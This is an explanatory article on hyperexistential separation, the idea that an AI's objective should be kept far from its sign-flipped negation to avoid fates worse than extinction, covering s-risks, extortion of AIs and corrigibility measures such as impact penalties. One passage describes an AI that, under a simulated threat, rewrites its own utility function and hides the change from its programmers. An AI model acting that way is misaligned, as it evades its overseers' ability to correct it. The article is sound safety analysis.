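# Hyperexistential separation: keeping an AI's objective far from its negation

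## Utility functions, their worst outcomes, and the origin of the idea

Hyperexistential separation is the principle that an advanced AI system's design should be far from any design that would bring about a fate worse than human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He argued that a small error, such as a flipped sign in the objective, could turn a machine that pursued everything humans value into one that pursued the opposite. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

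### What a minus sign does

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent with that function tries to make the number as high as it can. The outcomes with the highest and lowest numbers are the function's maximum and minimum. Because the function ranks every outcome, it also identifies the worst one, even though an agent that works as intended would only use that information to avoid it.

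Let V be the function that would fully capture human values. V is an idealisation, as nobody has written it down and people disagree about what it would contain. Its negation, −V, gives each outcome the same number with the opposite sign, which reverses every comparison. If V(a) is greater than V(b), then −V(a) is less than −V(b), so the worst outcome under V is the best under −V. Maximising −V is therefore the same as minimising V.

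A toy example with four outcomes makes this concrete. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | V | −V |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing: people get a future that goes very well | +100 | −100 |
| The present world continues | +10 | −10 |
| Paperclip outcome: an AI kills everyone and turns all matter into paperclips | 0 | 0 |
| A universe of torment | −1000 | +1000 |

The V-maximiser picks flourishing, which it scores at +100. The −V-maximiser picks the universe of torment, which it scores at +1000. It ranks extinction a distant second, because dead people cannot suffer. The field's standard example of plain extinction comes from a third kind of agent, the paperclip maximiser. Its utility function counts paperclips and gives human welfare neither positive nor negative weight, and it kills people because they are made of matter it can use.

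Doubling every number in the V column, or adding 50 to each, leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent behaves the same way. The zero point is also a convention. The table sets it at extinction, but it could be set elsewhere. Multiplying V by −1 is a tiny edit to the formula, but it reverses the ranking, so the agent now pursues the outcomes it would have most avoided.

The sizes of the numbers matter under uncertainty, when an agent weighs each outcome by its probability. Suppose an AI project will lead to torment with probability p and to flourishing otherwise. Its expected value under V is 100 − 1100p, which reaches zero when p is 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, certain extinction has a higher expected value than the project. If torment scores −1,000,000 instead of −1000, the break-even probability drops to about one in ten thousand. Two people can therefore agree on how likely a disaster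 is but disagree about whether to run the project, because they assign different values to torment.

### Worse than extinction

Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI whose results are worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. In the toy table, these are the outcomes with values below zero.

Ordinary existential risk is a broader category. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "existential AI risk" for outcomes that permanently destroy humanity's potential or drastically curtail it, and "AI extinction risk" only for the death of all humans. It classifies outcomes as disruption or catastrophe from which people can recover, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment, or extinction. None of these categories is specifically for outcomes worse than extinction. A universe of torment with humans still alive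 in it would presumably count as permanent disempowerment, along with a future where people live in comfort but no longer decide anything. That grouping may be harmless for most purposes, but it hides the distinction that matters for this topic, between outcomes worse than extinction and all others.

The wider literature uses the term "s-risk", short for suffering risk, for such outcomes. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They note that many people think some conditions are worse than death, and cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients in which a majority said this of incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed. They then apply the same idea to civilisations.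 The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier charted risks by how many people they affect and how severe they are, with a "hellish" level of severity beyond the "terminal" one, but had placed no concrete outcomes at the hellish level. Sotala and Gloor add a "global hellscape" there.

An s-risk need not be worse than extinction, though, because it is defined by the amount of suffering, regardless of how much happiness exists beside it. Suppose a civilisation has 10^20 people and one in a million lives in torment. That is 10^14 people, hundreds of times the number of humans ever born, so it counts as astronomical suffering. A classical utilitarian, who subtracts suffering from happiness, could still rate this civilisation far above an empty universe, while someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would rate it below. Sotala and Gloor describe both positions and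 use separate names for cases where suffering predominates: a "net suffering outcome", in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and a "pan-generational" one, in which they do so across everyone who will ever live. Even a classical utilitarian would want to avoid the second under all circumstances.

The same disagreement affects the toy table. Classical utilitarians, as Sotala and Gloor describe them, may count 10^20 miserable lives as exactly as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. On that view the bottom row should perhaps read −100, which would raise the break-even probability from 9% to 50%. The −1000 reflects a judgement, shared by many people, that the worst futures are worse than the best ones are good.

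Not every hyperexistential outcome is an s-risk. If an AI killed everyone except a thousand people and tortured those, the outcome would be worse than the paperclip outcome by most people's values, but it would not exceed the suffering in Earth's history. EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe*, a wiki entry from the effective altruism community, gives "hyperexistential catastrophe" as another name for its subject, but excludes such small cases by requiring negative value on an astronomical scale. Hyperexistential risk, in Yudkowsky's sense, is always a property of an AI design, whereas s-risks can have other sources. Sotala and Gloor discuss some s-risks that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might prevent.

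### The monsters near a friendly AI

The idea predates the name "hyperexistential separation". In the early 2010s, the Singularity Institute hoped to see a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals were good for humanity. The argument for attempting one was that an AI built without such care would almost certainly kill everyone, so even a poor chance of success was better than none. On LessWrong, the web forum where much of this discussion took place, some people began to doubt that conclusion.

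One of them was a game developer whose post *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* was online by 13 May 2012. The draft claimed that "true monsters" lie close to a friendly AI, and closer to it than to an AI that nobody tried to make friendly. One of its examples is an AI that sincerely loves mankind, concludes that mankind should be put down like an old, sick dog, and releases a virus that keeps people blissfully happy until it kills them. Another cuts each person's brain in two to satisfy the slightly different desires of the hemispheres. Because these AIs care about people, their mistakes affect people directly. The developer compared trying to build a friendly AI to searching a minefield with a detector that works by hitting the ground.

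In the second half of the draft, the developer argued that an AI with no special concern for humans might well leave them alone. Evolution, the developer pointed out, is an optimisation process with no friendliness, yet it produced a species that signs treaties to protect whales. Critics in the comments were unconvinced. One replied that nearly all AIs would do something, that doing things takes resources, and that humans are made of resources and live where the AI starts. Yudkowsky's later principle assumes that an arbitrary powerful AI probably does kill everyone, and it concerns outcomes worse than that, so it does not depend on the developer's argument.

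A commenter summarized the draft's argument in three steps. First, as AI designs get closer to a friendly one, they can become much worse for mankind than random AIs that just kill us. Second, human error, from coding mistakes to bad decisions under stress, makes it almost certain that a team will build either a bad random AI or a monstrous nearly friendly one, even if the team believes its design is good. Third, it is therefore not obvious that pushing towards friendly AI helps.

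A critic replied to the original wording of the second step that people are not reliable enough to get that close, and are "far, far more likely to build one of the AIs that just kill us". This is a good reply to the claim that monsters are the likely result, and the commenter reworded the step to allow for ordinary failure. The reply is weaker against the first step, which concerns what happens to a team that does get close. The critic conceded that there was "a good point contained therein", but held that a worse-than-extinction AI was a lot less likely than a merely lethal one. If both sides are right, clumsy teams mostly risk extinction, and competent teams are the ones that risk something worse. Brian Tomasik's essay on "near misses" at Reducing Suffering discusses this possibility.

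Another commenter made an objection that is harder to answer, which was that the draft's examples of bad outcomes all seemed better than dying. Someone killed by bliss still dies, and the happiness beforehand hardly makes the death worse, so these examples belong near zero on the toy table. The draft gave reasons to think that near-friendly AIs would do strange things to people, but it did not describe a path from +100 to −1000.

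Another LessWrong thread from the same month, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, did. It reproduced a criticism by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky saw a more than 90% chance of an outcome about as bad as one an unfriendly AI would cause, even if the institute built an AI after formally arguing for its friendliness and having 100 experts check it. One participant proposed assigning a value of zero to a universe without minds and asking about AIs that produce something lower. Another suggested calling these "evil AI". The first then suggested that evil AI was more probable if people aimed for friendliness than if they did not. When asked for reasons, participants linked to earlier posts, including the draft, but one gave a mechanism, replying that the easiest way to build an evil AI is to try to build a friendly one and "get the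 sign of something wrong". Such an error moves the AI from the V column of the table to the −V column.

Yudkowsky also wrote in the thread, and took the other side: "Most math kills you quietly, neatly, and cleanly". He meant that an AI with an arbitrary goal causes extinction and nothing more elaborate. (He allowed one exception, involving speculative bargains between distant superintelligences, and asked people to stop discussing it.) The two remarks are compatible because most goals have nothing to do with human welfare, and −V is unusual in being entirely about it. A programmer is unlikely to create −V by accident unless the AI already contains V.

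By the following year the matter had become a research question. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records an October 2013 meeting at which Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, questioned MIRI about its plans. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained that he had changed his mind earlier that year in favour of technical research because only people trying to build the systems could answer some strategic questions. Two of these were how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones in the space of possible minds, and how much extra effort it would take to get past them once somebody knew how to build a general AI. The questions are based on a picture in which a region of terrible designs surrounds a small region of good ones. If the surrounding region is wide, partial progress on friendliness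 could leave the world worse off than no progress, whereas if it is narrow, the problem hardly matters in practice. Muehlhauser did not guess at the answer. At the same meeting, Yudkowsky gave a simpler reason for MIRI's work, which was that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own.

Yudkowsky turned the worry into advice for designers in his page on hyperexistential risk. The page was first published on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, and is now on LessWrong's wiki. It was last edited on 5 December 2017, so the text may be somewhat older. The term "hyperexistential catastrophe" may also be older, since EA Forum cites both Yudkowsky's page and a talk Bostrom gave in July 2014 for it.

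The page uses "design space" to mean the set of all possible AI designs, with some notion of how large a change turns one into another. Two designs are neighbours if a small change, such as a wrong sign in a line of code, turns one into the other, however different their effects on the world. A Task AGI is an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs for its operators and does not pursue human values as a whole. It might design a vaccine on request and then stop. Yudkowsky's advice is mainly for the first Task AGIs, whose builders could not yet be sure that the machine would follow the objective they wrote down.

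## The argument for keeping an AI's objective far from its negation

Yudkowsky presents separation as a principle in its own right because it does not seem to follow from the other principles of AI alignment. The argument for it concerns the first team to build a powerful general AI, and its strongest form has seven premises.

1. The team cannot be certain that its AI will pursue the objective they wrote down.
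2. An AI with V as its objective contains everything it needs to work out which outcome is worst under V.
3. A small corruption of that AI, such as a flipped sign, produces an AI that maximises −V.
4. V's worst outcome is also the most effective threat against an AI that pursues V, so if the AI responds to threats, others have a reason to prepare that outcome.
5. The worst outcomes under V are so bad that even a tiny probability of them is worth reducing.
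6. They are a narrow target. An AI is very unlikely to bring them about unless something in its design picks them out, so a design can stay far from all of them.
7. A limited AI without V is good enough for the jobs that matter most at that stage.

The team should therefore choose a design far from any that would produce a fate worse than extinction, which means leaving V out.

Yudkowsky imagines that the team has written down V exactly, so the only open question is whether the AI will follow it. Better knowledge of human values does not make the AI more likely to follow V, and it makes the outcome worse if the sign of V flips. Brian Tomasik's essay at Reducing Suffering gives the example of someone who persuades the world that insects matter morally. If the builders then include insects in V and the sign flips, the AI torments astronomical numbers of ants and cockroaches.

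Premise 7 is easy to overlook. Without it, the argument would show that including V is dangerous, but not that a team could manage without V.

### Corruption and extortion

The corruption in premise 3 could come from a cosmic ray that changes one bit in memory, or from a programmer leaving out a minus sign. The AI would keep all its skill and knowledge, but its preferences would reverse. Yudkowsky calls this kind of event a "simple negative miracle", meaning roughly bad luck that takes few words to describe.

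The extortion in premise 4 doesn't require the AI to malfunction. Suppose an AI pursues V faithfully and expects to bring about flourishing, worth +100 in the toy table from the previous section. Someone demands a share of its resources, and giving in would lower the value to 90. Let q be the probability the AI assigns to the threatener following through if it refuses. If the threat is to kill everyone (0), refusing has an expected value of 100 − 100q, so giving in is better only when q is above 10%. If the threat is a universe of torment (−1000), refusing has an expected value of 100 − 1100q, so giving in is better once q exceeds 1/110, or about 0.9%. A threatener who knows V will therefore threaten torment, because that threat works with one-eleventh of the credibility.

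A threatener who gets its way has no need to act, but people could still be hurt, because the AI might refuse or the threatener might carry out some threats so that others believe the rest. Yudkowsky claims only that such threats could raise the probability of the worst outcomes. The danger depends on the AI's decision theory, the rule by which it chooses between actions. If an AI would never give in, nobody gains by threatening it. Yudkowsky is worried about a team that is not sure its AI would never give in.

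The threatener could be a rival AI on Earth, but Yudkowsky and others at MIRI also worried about threats from distant superintelligences. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes an AI that imagines what a paperclip maximiser elsewhere would do. The AI concludes that the maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own utility function to make paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. The maximiser does not have to send a message, because the AI works out the threat for itself. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* adds that a distant superintelligence could give such a threat force by simulating many copies of the AI, so that the AI cannot tell whether it is one of them.

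A reader called this worry "really unconcerning" and said that AI researchers would dismiss it as crazy, making better-founded concerns harder to raise. Someone replied that a limited AI might be designed to use only a fraction of its intelligence, yet contain a model of something smaller and hostile that had no such limits. Even the person who replied would not have ranked this problem high among the things to explain to doubters. The extortion premise does not depend on this problem, though. Sotala and Gloor describe a more ordinary case, in which several superintelligences coexist and one has the goal of reducing suffering. The others could then create suffering to make it do what they want. That goal is far simpler than V, so an AI can be open to extortion without holding all human values.

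Better engineering protects against the cosmic ray more than against extortion. Error-correcting memory would fix the error the ray causes, but it would do nothing about extortion, which works best against an AI that pursues V reliably.

### Why extinction gets different treatment

Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep an AI far from causing fates worse than extinction, but that they can't also keep it far from causing extinction. Any Task AGI powerful enough to save the world would destroy it if somebody removed its internal limiters. For example, the same ability that lets an AI design molecular machines to cure a disease lets it design machines that kill, and only its restrictions and its choice of task determine which it does.

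Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator. One that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close in design space to one that gets −34. Nobody worries about how close they are, and engineers just try to prevent the errors that would lead from one to the other. He thinks preventing errors is plausibly the best anyone can do about extinction.

An AI needs more than power to cause a fate worse than extinction. With most simple objectives, a powerful AI would kill people as a side effect. But a scenario like Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, in which a computer keeps the last humans alive in order to torture them, requires an AI that specifically seeks or identifies outcomes of very low value. A designer cannot remove the power without making the AI useless, but might be able to remove the information it would need to aim at such outcomes.

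The worst outcomes are very unlikely to arise by chance, yet one small error can produce them. Suppose, for illustration, that V takes a million bits to write down. Then −V also takes about a million bits, because it is V with a minus sign in front. If an AI's objective came from a million coin flips, the chance of getting −V would be one in 2 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero. But once a team has written V, changing a single bit is enough to turn it into −V.

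Yudkowsky's later work still treats extinction as the normal result of failure. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, describes extinction as "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, and the alternatives as niche scenarios. The LessWrong post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* illustrates the same asymmetry with a shooting range, where it is much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target.

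The post's author put the chance of astronomical suffering by shortly after superintelligence arrives at between 0.1% and 10%, and did not conclude that the danger was negligible. The author expected several powerful AIs to exist at once and thought that one coordination failure among them could start a war. Someone may also aim at a small target on purpose, which is the concern behind premise 4.

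### Two factors in the risk

The case for separation is easier to assess if one splits the risk from corruption into two factors:

P(fate worse than extinction) = P(error) × P(the error leads to a fate worse than extinction)

Careful coding lowers the first factor and separation lowers the second. The numbers in this table are invented and only show how the factors combine.

| Design | Chance of an error | Chance that an error leads to a fate worse than extinction | Product |
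|---|---|---|---|
| Contains V, ordinary coding | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Contains V, careful coding | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1000 | 1 in 10 million |
| No V, ordinary coding | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| No V, careful coding | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion |

Now suppose that half of all errors kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 200 with ordinary coding and 1 in 20,000 with careful coding, whether or not the design contains V. A team that relied on separation alone would be less likely than the careful team to cause the worst outcomes but a hundred times more likely to cause extinction. Separation is therefore a supplement to careful coding, and Yudkowsky treats it as one.

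Whether separation is worth adding depends on premise 5. If torment scores −1000, as in the toy table, the risk that remains in the second row lowers expected value by about 0.0001 points, which is negligible. If torment scores minus one trillion, the same risk lowers it by 100,000 points, a thousand times what flourishing is worth. Even the risk in the last row then lowers it by 100 points, which cancels the benefit of flourishing. People therefore have little reason to give up anything for separation unless they think the worst futures are vastly worse than the best are good, in which case they have reason to give up a lot.

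Yudkowsky has another reason for not relying on the first factor, which he calls Murphy-proofing. A team will naturally try to prevent errors and may succeed, but its reasoning about how well it has succeeded could also be wrong. Suppose the careful team is 99% sure that its error rate is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that it has misunderstood something and the true rate is 1 in 10. Its overall chance of an error is then about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times the figure it would have quoted, and nearly all of that comes from the misunderstanding. With separation, it would take further bad luck for the error to end in the worst way. (The team could also be wrong about how well it has separated its design, of course. It would then need to be wrong about two different things.)

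The formula leaves out extortion. A similar formula for extortion would multiply the chance that somebody successfully threatens the AI by the chance that this ends in a fate worse than extinction. Separation lowers the second chance here too, because an AI that does not rank torment below death gives a threatener no reason to choose torment over death.

### How narrow the target is

Yudkowsky is not certain of premise 6, which supports the special treatment of the worst outcomes. He says that only a small range of designs would lead to such outcomes, but adds "or at least it seems this way and we sure hope so". He could be wrong in several ways.

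Some outcomes involve suffering as a by-product. Arbital's *Mindcrime* is named after Bostrom's term for moral harm that an AI does in the course of its own thinking. An AI that wants to predict people accurately may run models of them detailed enough to be people. It might model many possible versions of each human, so the victims could far outnumber the world's population. The page estimates that the harm could be orders of magnitude larger than all human tragedy to date. It doesn't call this an astronomical disaster, because humanity would still have its future. That future would be lost too if the AI also killed everyone.

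Sotala and Gloor discuss a related possibility called suffering subroutines. Pain evolved as a way of guiding behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way. A superintelligence that needed worker robots or software agents might give them pain for the same reason, and might not give them pleasure as well. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones lead individuals to build up skills and relationships over time. A superintelligence that wanted only obedient workers would have more use for the negative ones. How much suffering this would produce depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

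Neither of these requires an AI to represent V, and a paperclip maximiser could do both, so keeping V out of the design does not prevent them. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's definition, which uses the paperclip outcome as its dividing line. If real paperclip maximisers would run large numbers of suffering minds along the way, many ordinary lethal AIs are already on the wrong side of that line. Tomasik argues in an essay at Reducing Suffering that it is not obvious that near misses carry more total suffering risk than paperclip maximisers, because the latter would have no objection to simulating creatures in agony whenever that was useful.

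Other cases arise close to V, without reaching −V. Tomasik imagines an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but has a slightly wrong idea of what a happy mind is, so it creates minds with severe depression or schizophrenia. Sotala and Gloor, using Bostrom's term "flawed realization", worry about an AI that learns human values but gives too much weight to the wrong ones. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they considered the risk of improper dreams more important than the pain. An AI that took such values seriously could allow a great deal of suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that even without a technical failure, an AI aligned with present-day values could preserve and amplify their neglect of suffering.

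These cases mean that more AI designs could lead to outcomes worse than extinction, but they do not all weaken the argument. Near misses happen to teams that try to give an AI human values, so they are another reason for an early team not to try. By-product suffering does weaken the argument, because an AI anywhere in design space can cause it. However, Tomasik points out that suffering would be vastly less dense when it is incidental than when an AI optimises for it. Outcomes somewhat worse than extinction may therefore be common among powerful AIs, while outcomes near the very bottom of the scale still seem to require something that aims at them. Premise 6 is much more plausible for these worst outcomes, which account for most of the expected harm for anyone whose scale runs to minus one trillion.

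### The 2022 list

Yudkowsky returned to the principle in an online novel he was writing with a co-author. In the story, a secret project has worked out how to build a "Bounded Thing", an AI that carries out a single task or class of tasks without destroying the world. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), he announced that he was spending an afternoon listing principles of corrigibility for the book, and challenged readers to write a better list first. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or switch it off. One entry in his list is "design-space anti-optimization separation".

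The entry summarises the 2017 argument. The builders would never put their true utility function into a rushed creation, even if they could, because its minimum would be an outcome they did not want. An AI that maximises the function is already able to minimise it and lacks only the goal of doing so. The entry adds that separation is a backup for other safeguards. Other principles on the list should already protect the AI from blackmail, and its builders should already have made sure that no cosmic ray can flip the sign of its utility function. Separation matters if those safeguards fail.

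A related principle limits utilities to a range from 0 to 1 and requires normal operation to use most of that range. Suppose the AI expects a result worth 0.9, ordinary failure scores 0.1, and the worst possible outcome scores 0. A threatener demands a tenth of the AI's expected result. By the same calculation as before, the AI does better to give in if it thinks a threat of the worst outcome is more than 10% credible, or a threat of ordinary failure more than about 11% credible. Threatening the worst outcome is therefore only slightly more effective than threatening ordinary failure, whereas in the unbounded example it was eleven times as effective as threatening extinction.

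The bound is much weaker protection against a flipped sign. Squeezing the numbers together does not change their order, so a reversed AI that searches for the best available outcome will still end up at the outcome the original objective ranked lowest. Mild optimisation, a separate entry on the list, would help more because the AI looks only for adequate solutions and then stops.

Whitelisting means listing what the AI is allowed to do or think about. Such a list need not mention the disasters it is supposed to prevent, whereas a list of forbidden things describes them. Likewise, the AI should find out only what it needs to know for its task.

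Another item on the list is that the AI should not model other minds in accurate detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that could be very good at understanding materials and technology but would have only simple, pre-approved models of people. It would be hard to blackmail, because a threat works only on an AI that considers what the threatener will do. The restriction would also reduce mindcrime, which separation does not address. But an AI that cannot understand minds is little help in working out what people value, or even what its programmers mean. A reader commented that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a loss of usefulness for safety.

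If these barriers failed independently, their failure probabilities would multiply like the two factors above, so three barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. The same reader gave a reason to doubt that they are independent. In the reader's view, an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble elsewhere. A team that misunderstands its AI badly enough to break one barrier may well break the others, and the true figure could then be closer to one in ten. Separation has some advantage here, because an AI that lacks a description of the worst outcomes cannot use one, whatever else has gone wrong, though the team still has to be right that the description is missing.

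Readers disagreed about the value of such a list. One reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* objected that the list was at the wrong level of abstraction, and that designers need to know which ways of producing or running an AI make it corrigible. Another reader pictured corrigible and incorrigible behaviour as two basins and sorted the useful principles by their effect on them. Some make the safe basin harder to leave, some put the dangerous one further away or make it less lethal, and some close off "tunnels" between the two. The reader thought these tunnels were basically what made the worst case hard to solve. A sign flip is a good example of a tunnel, because a single small change connects two very different kinds of behaviour.

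### No general value learning

Yudkowsky concludes that an early Task AGI should not aim to learn human values in general, which conflicts with a popular approach to alignment. Since nobody can write V down, many researchers have hoped to build AIs that learn human values from evidence, such as how people behave. Such an AI would start with only an instruction to find out what V is, an objective Yudkowsky calls a meta-utility function, U′. He argues that this does not help, because if U′ contains enough information to identify all of V, it also contains enough to identify V's worst outcomes. A corruption that reverses the AI's preferences after it has learned V is as bad as one that reverses a V the programmers typed in.

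Sotala and Gloor recommend research on separation alongside research on aligning AIs with human values, and over the long run the two need not conflict. They do conflict for the first powerful AI, because alignment research aims to give the machine V, which separation aims to keep out of it. Yudkowsky's advice covers only that early period, when the builders cannot yet trust their work. Even then he allows a limited kind of learning, from examples in which people give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label.

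## Leaving out everything worse than death

Yudkowsky's own remedy is to build a Task AGI whose objective doesn't describe any outcome worse than death. In this design, the AI avoids changing the world except in ways its operators have approved. Where it has to learn from examples that people have labelled, the labels don't distinguish death from anything worse.

### Avoiding impacts

Suppose the operators want a vaccine. They approve the changes the job requires, such as using the lab's equipment and filling vials, and the AI looks for a plan that makes the vaccine and changes little else. A universe of torment would be an enormous unapproved change, so the AI avoids it, just as it would avoid draining a lake. The AI needs a way to measure how much it changes, but it does not need to know what torment is or why people would object to it.

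Let T be 1 if the AI makes the vaccine and 0 if it does not. Let I be its unapproved impact, from 0 for none to 1 for the largest amount the AI counts. The objective is then U = T − I. Yudkowsky claims that flipping the sign of such a U does not point the AI at anything worse than the paperclip outcome, and that removing some components before flipping the rest does not either. Flipping each component separately gives these scores:

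| Outcome | T − I (as intended) | −T − I (task flipped) | T + I (penalty flipped) | −T + I (both flipped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine made, little else changes | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| The AI does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclip outcome | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| A universe of torment | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

If only the task flips, the AI's best option is to do nothing. If the penalty flips, the AI tries to change as much as it can, which probably kills everyone. It can score 2 by making the vaccine first. Torment doesn't score higher than extinction in any column, so the claim holds for this objective. But the penalty that restrains a working AI rewards destruction when reversed, so this design accepts a higher risk of extinction from a sign flip in return for a lower risk of torment.

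A bare task objective, T with no penalty, has a milder negation. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a 2023 repost from Yudkowsky's novel, gives the example of an animated broom told to fill a cauldron. A reversed broom has to leave the cauldron unfilled, which it can usually do by standing still. The original broom keeps pouring and floods the workshop if nobody specifies how long the cauldron must stay full, or that a 99.9% chance of its being full is as good as 99.99%. A reversed broom with the same flaws might kill everyone who could ever fill the cauldron. With a time limit and a standard of "good enough", either broom can stop early. A well-bounded task therefore provides much of the separation by itself, and the impact penalty mainly prevents ordinary disasters.

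Impact is also hard to define. According to the list, an AI told to reduce its impact as much as possible might try to freeze the whole universe, or cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, because a survivor goes on to affect the world. Operators could fix the second case by approving the patient's survival, but they can't approve every consequence in advance. The AI has to separate side effects from effects that almost any sensible way of doing the job would have. The list describes this distinction as much easier to put into words than into mathematics, especially when the AI is learning its own model of the world and the designers don't know what concepts that model will contain.

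### One label for death and everything worse

Some jobs require an AI to recognise harm, which its operators might teach it to do with examples. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the single "bad" label marks events the AI must avoid. Harms less serious than death get a different label, and the AI should report them to its operators. An AI trained this way could report that a drug causes blindness and refuse to make one that kills, without having been taught that some things are worse than death.

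Merging the labels changes one number in the toy table:

| Outcome | V | Merged labels | Merged labels, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +100 | +100 | −100 |
| The present world continues | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Paperclip outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A universe of torment | −1000 | 0 | 0 |

The flourishing row makes the columns easier to compare, although a Task AGI would have no score for flourishing. With merged labels, a flipped AI scores both extinction and torment at 0, the highest score available to it. It is therefore indifferent between them, and which one people get depends on something other than these scores.

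A flipped AI has reason to choose extinction over torment because extinction is easier to achieve and maintain. To keep a universe in torment, it has to keep people alive and stop them from escaping, whereas it has nothing more to do once everyone is dead. Suppose that extinction and torment both score 0, that attempts at them succeed 99.9% and 90% of the time respectively, and that failure leaves the present world in place at −10. The expected scores are −0.01 for extinction and −1 for torment, so the AI chooses extinction. Even an AI that picked at random among arrangements of matter that count as "bad" would almost certainly pick a lifeless one, because nearly all the ways of arranging the matter in a universe contain no living people.

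Resource use has a different effect if the designers write a penalty for it into the objective. Suppose they subtract 1 point for the resources that extinction would use and 5 for the resources that torment would use. An error that flips only the labels leaves these penalties in place, so extinction scores higher, at −1 against −5. An error that flips the whole objective turns the penalties into bonuses, so torment scores higher, at +5 against +1. A preference for plans that use fewer resources is therefore only reassuring if it comes from the difficulty of the plans themselves, or from some part of the system that the error does not affect.

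Learned labels may not produce an exact tie either. A trained classifier usually outputs a degree of confidence, which might be 97% that a painless death is "bad" and 99% that torture is. A flipped AI that sought the outcome most confidently classified as "bad" would then choose torture, although no labeller had ranked the two. Designers could restore the tie by treating everything above 90% as equally bad, as long as the AI never uses the raw confidence for anything else. Yudkowsky warns that a simple accident might still lead the AI to identify the true V and adopt it as a goal, and he claims only that merged labels move the design "substantially further away" from the worst outcomes.

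An indifferent AI could also acquire a reason to cause suffering. Like a paperclip maximiser, it might find simulated suffering useful, or another agent might offer it a reward for torturing people. Even a tiny reward would be enough, since the AI loses nothing by agreeing. An AI that fails to identify torment is therefore less safe than one that refuses to choose it. It is still much safer than a −V-maximiser, which would overcome any difficulty and sacrifice resources to bring about torment, whereas an indifferent AI would need some other reason to do so.

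### Objectives that count only happiness

An objective can also lack a description of torment because it counts only good things. In an essay at Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considers "positive utilitarianism", the view that happiness matters and suffering does not. The worst outcome under this view is a universe without happiness, such as an empty one. Replacing classical utilitarianism with negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, would not help with a sign flip, because both views have the same worst outcome. Tomasik adds, with a smiley, that protection against a sign flip may be the only good argument for positive utilitarianism.

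The harm from a sign flip depends on how much of a quantity the future would contain by default. Most possible futures contain very few paperclips compared with the number an AI could make, so a paperclip maximiser whose sign flips destroys only a few. The same is true of happiness. But an AI that tries to minimise suffering can prevent only the relatively small amount that would otherwise exist, and could create far more if its sign flips. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Preventing all of it then removes one unit of suffering, while a sign flip that maximises suffering adds about a million, so the objective does more harm than good once the chance of a flip exceeds about one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering is still quite positive among people who can research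 such questions, but is less sure that anyone should write it explicitly into an AI.

In the toy table, a happiness-only objective gives almost the same numbers as merged labels. A participant in a 2020 forum exchange pointed out that people in a universe of torment might still have an occasional moment of happiness, so torment would score slightly above 0 and a flipped AI would prefer paperclips. Someone else objected that the paperclip outcome is not worth 0, because killing everyone and ruining the universe is very bad by human values, even if no people are left. The first participant answered that an AI whose scores could not go below 0 would give killing everyone its lowest score.

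Both had a point, but the dispute was partly about where to put zero, which is only a convention. Raising every score in the V column by the same amount until none is negative would still leave torment at the bottom. But replacing every negative score with 0 changes the AI's behaviour, because the AI no longer ranks torment below extinction. The objector eventually said as well that designers could build an AI whose minimum was at the level of the paperclip outcome. The merged-label column does this, and can be written as max(V, 0) when extinction is at zero.

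But a happiness-only AI is dangerous when it works properly. It would choose a future with 101 units of happiness and 1000 of suffering over one with 100 units of happiness and no suffering. It would also keep creating minds it believed to be happy, and would not count it as a loss if many were miserable. Tomasik concludes that the safest moral view depends on which error one expects. If the AI has a slightly wrong idea of a happy mind, negative utilitarianism is safer, because a negative utilitarian AI would not fill the universe with minds.

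### Choosing between two disasters

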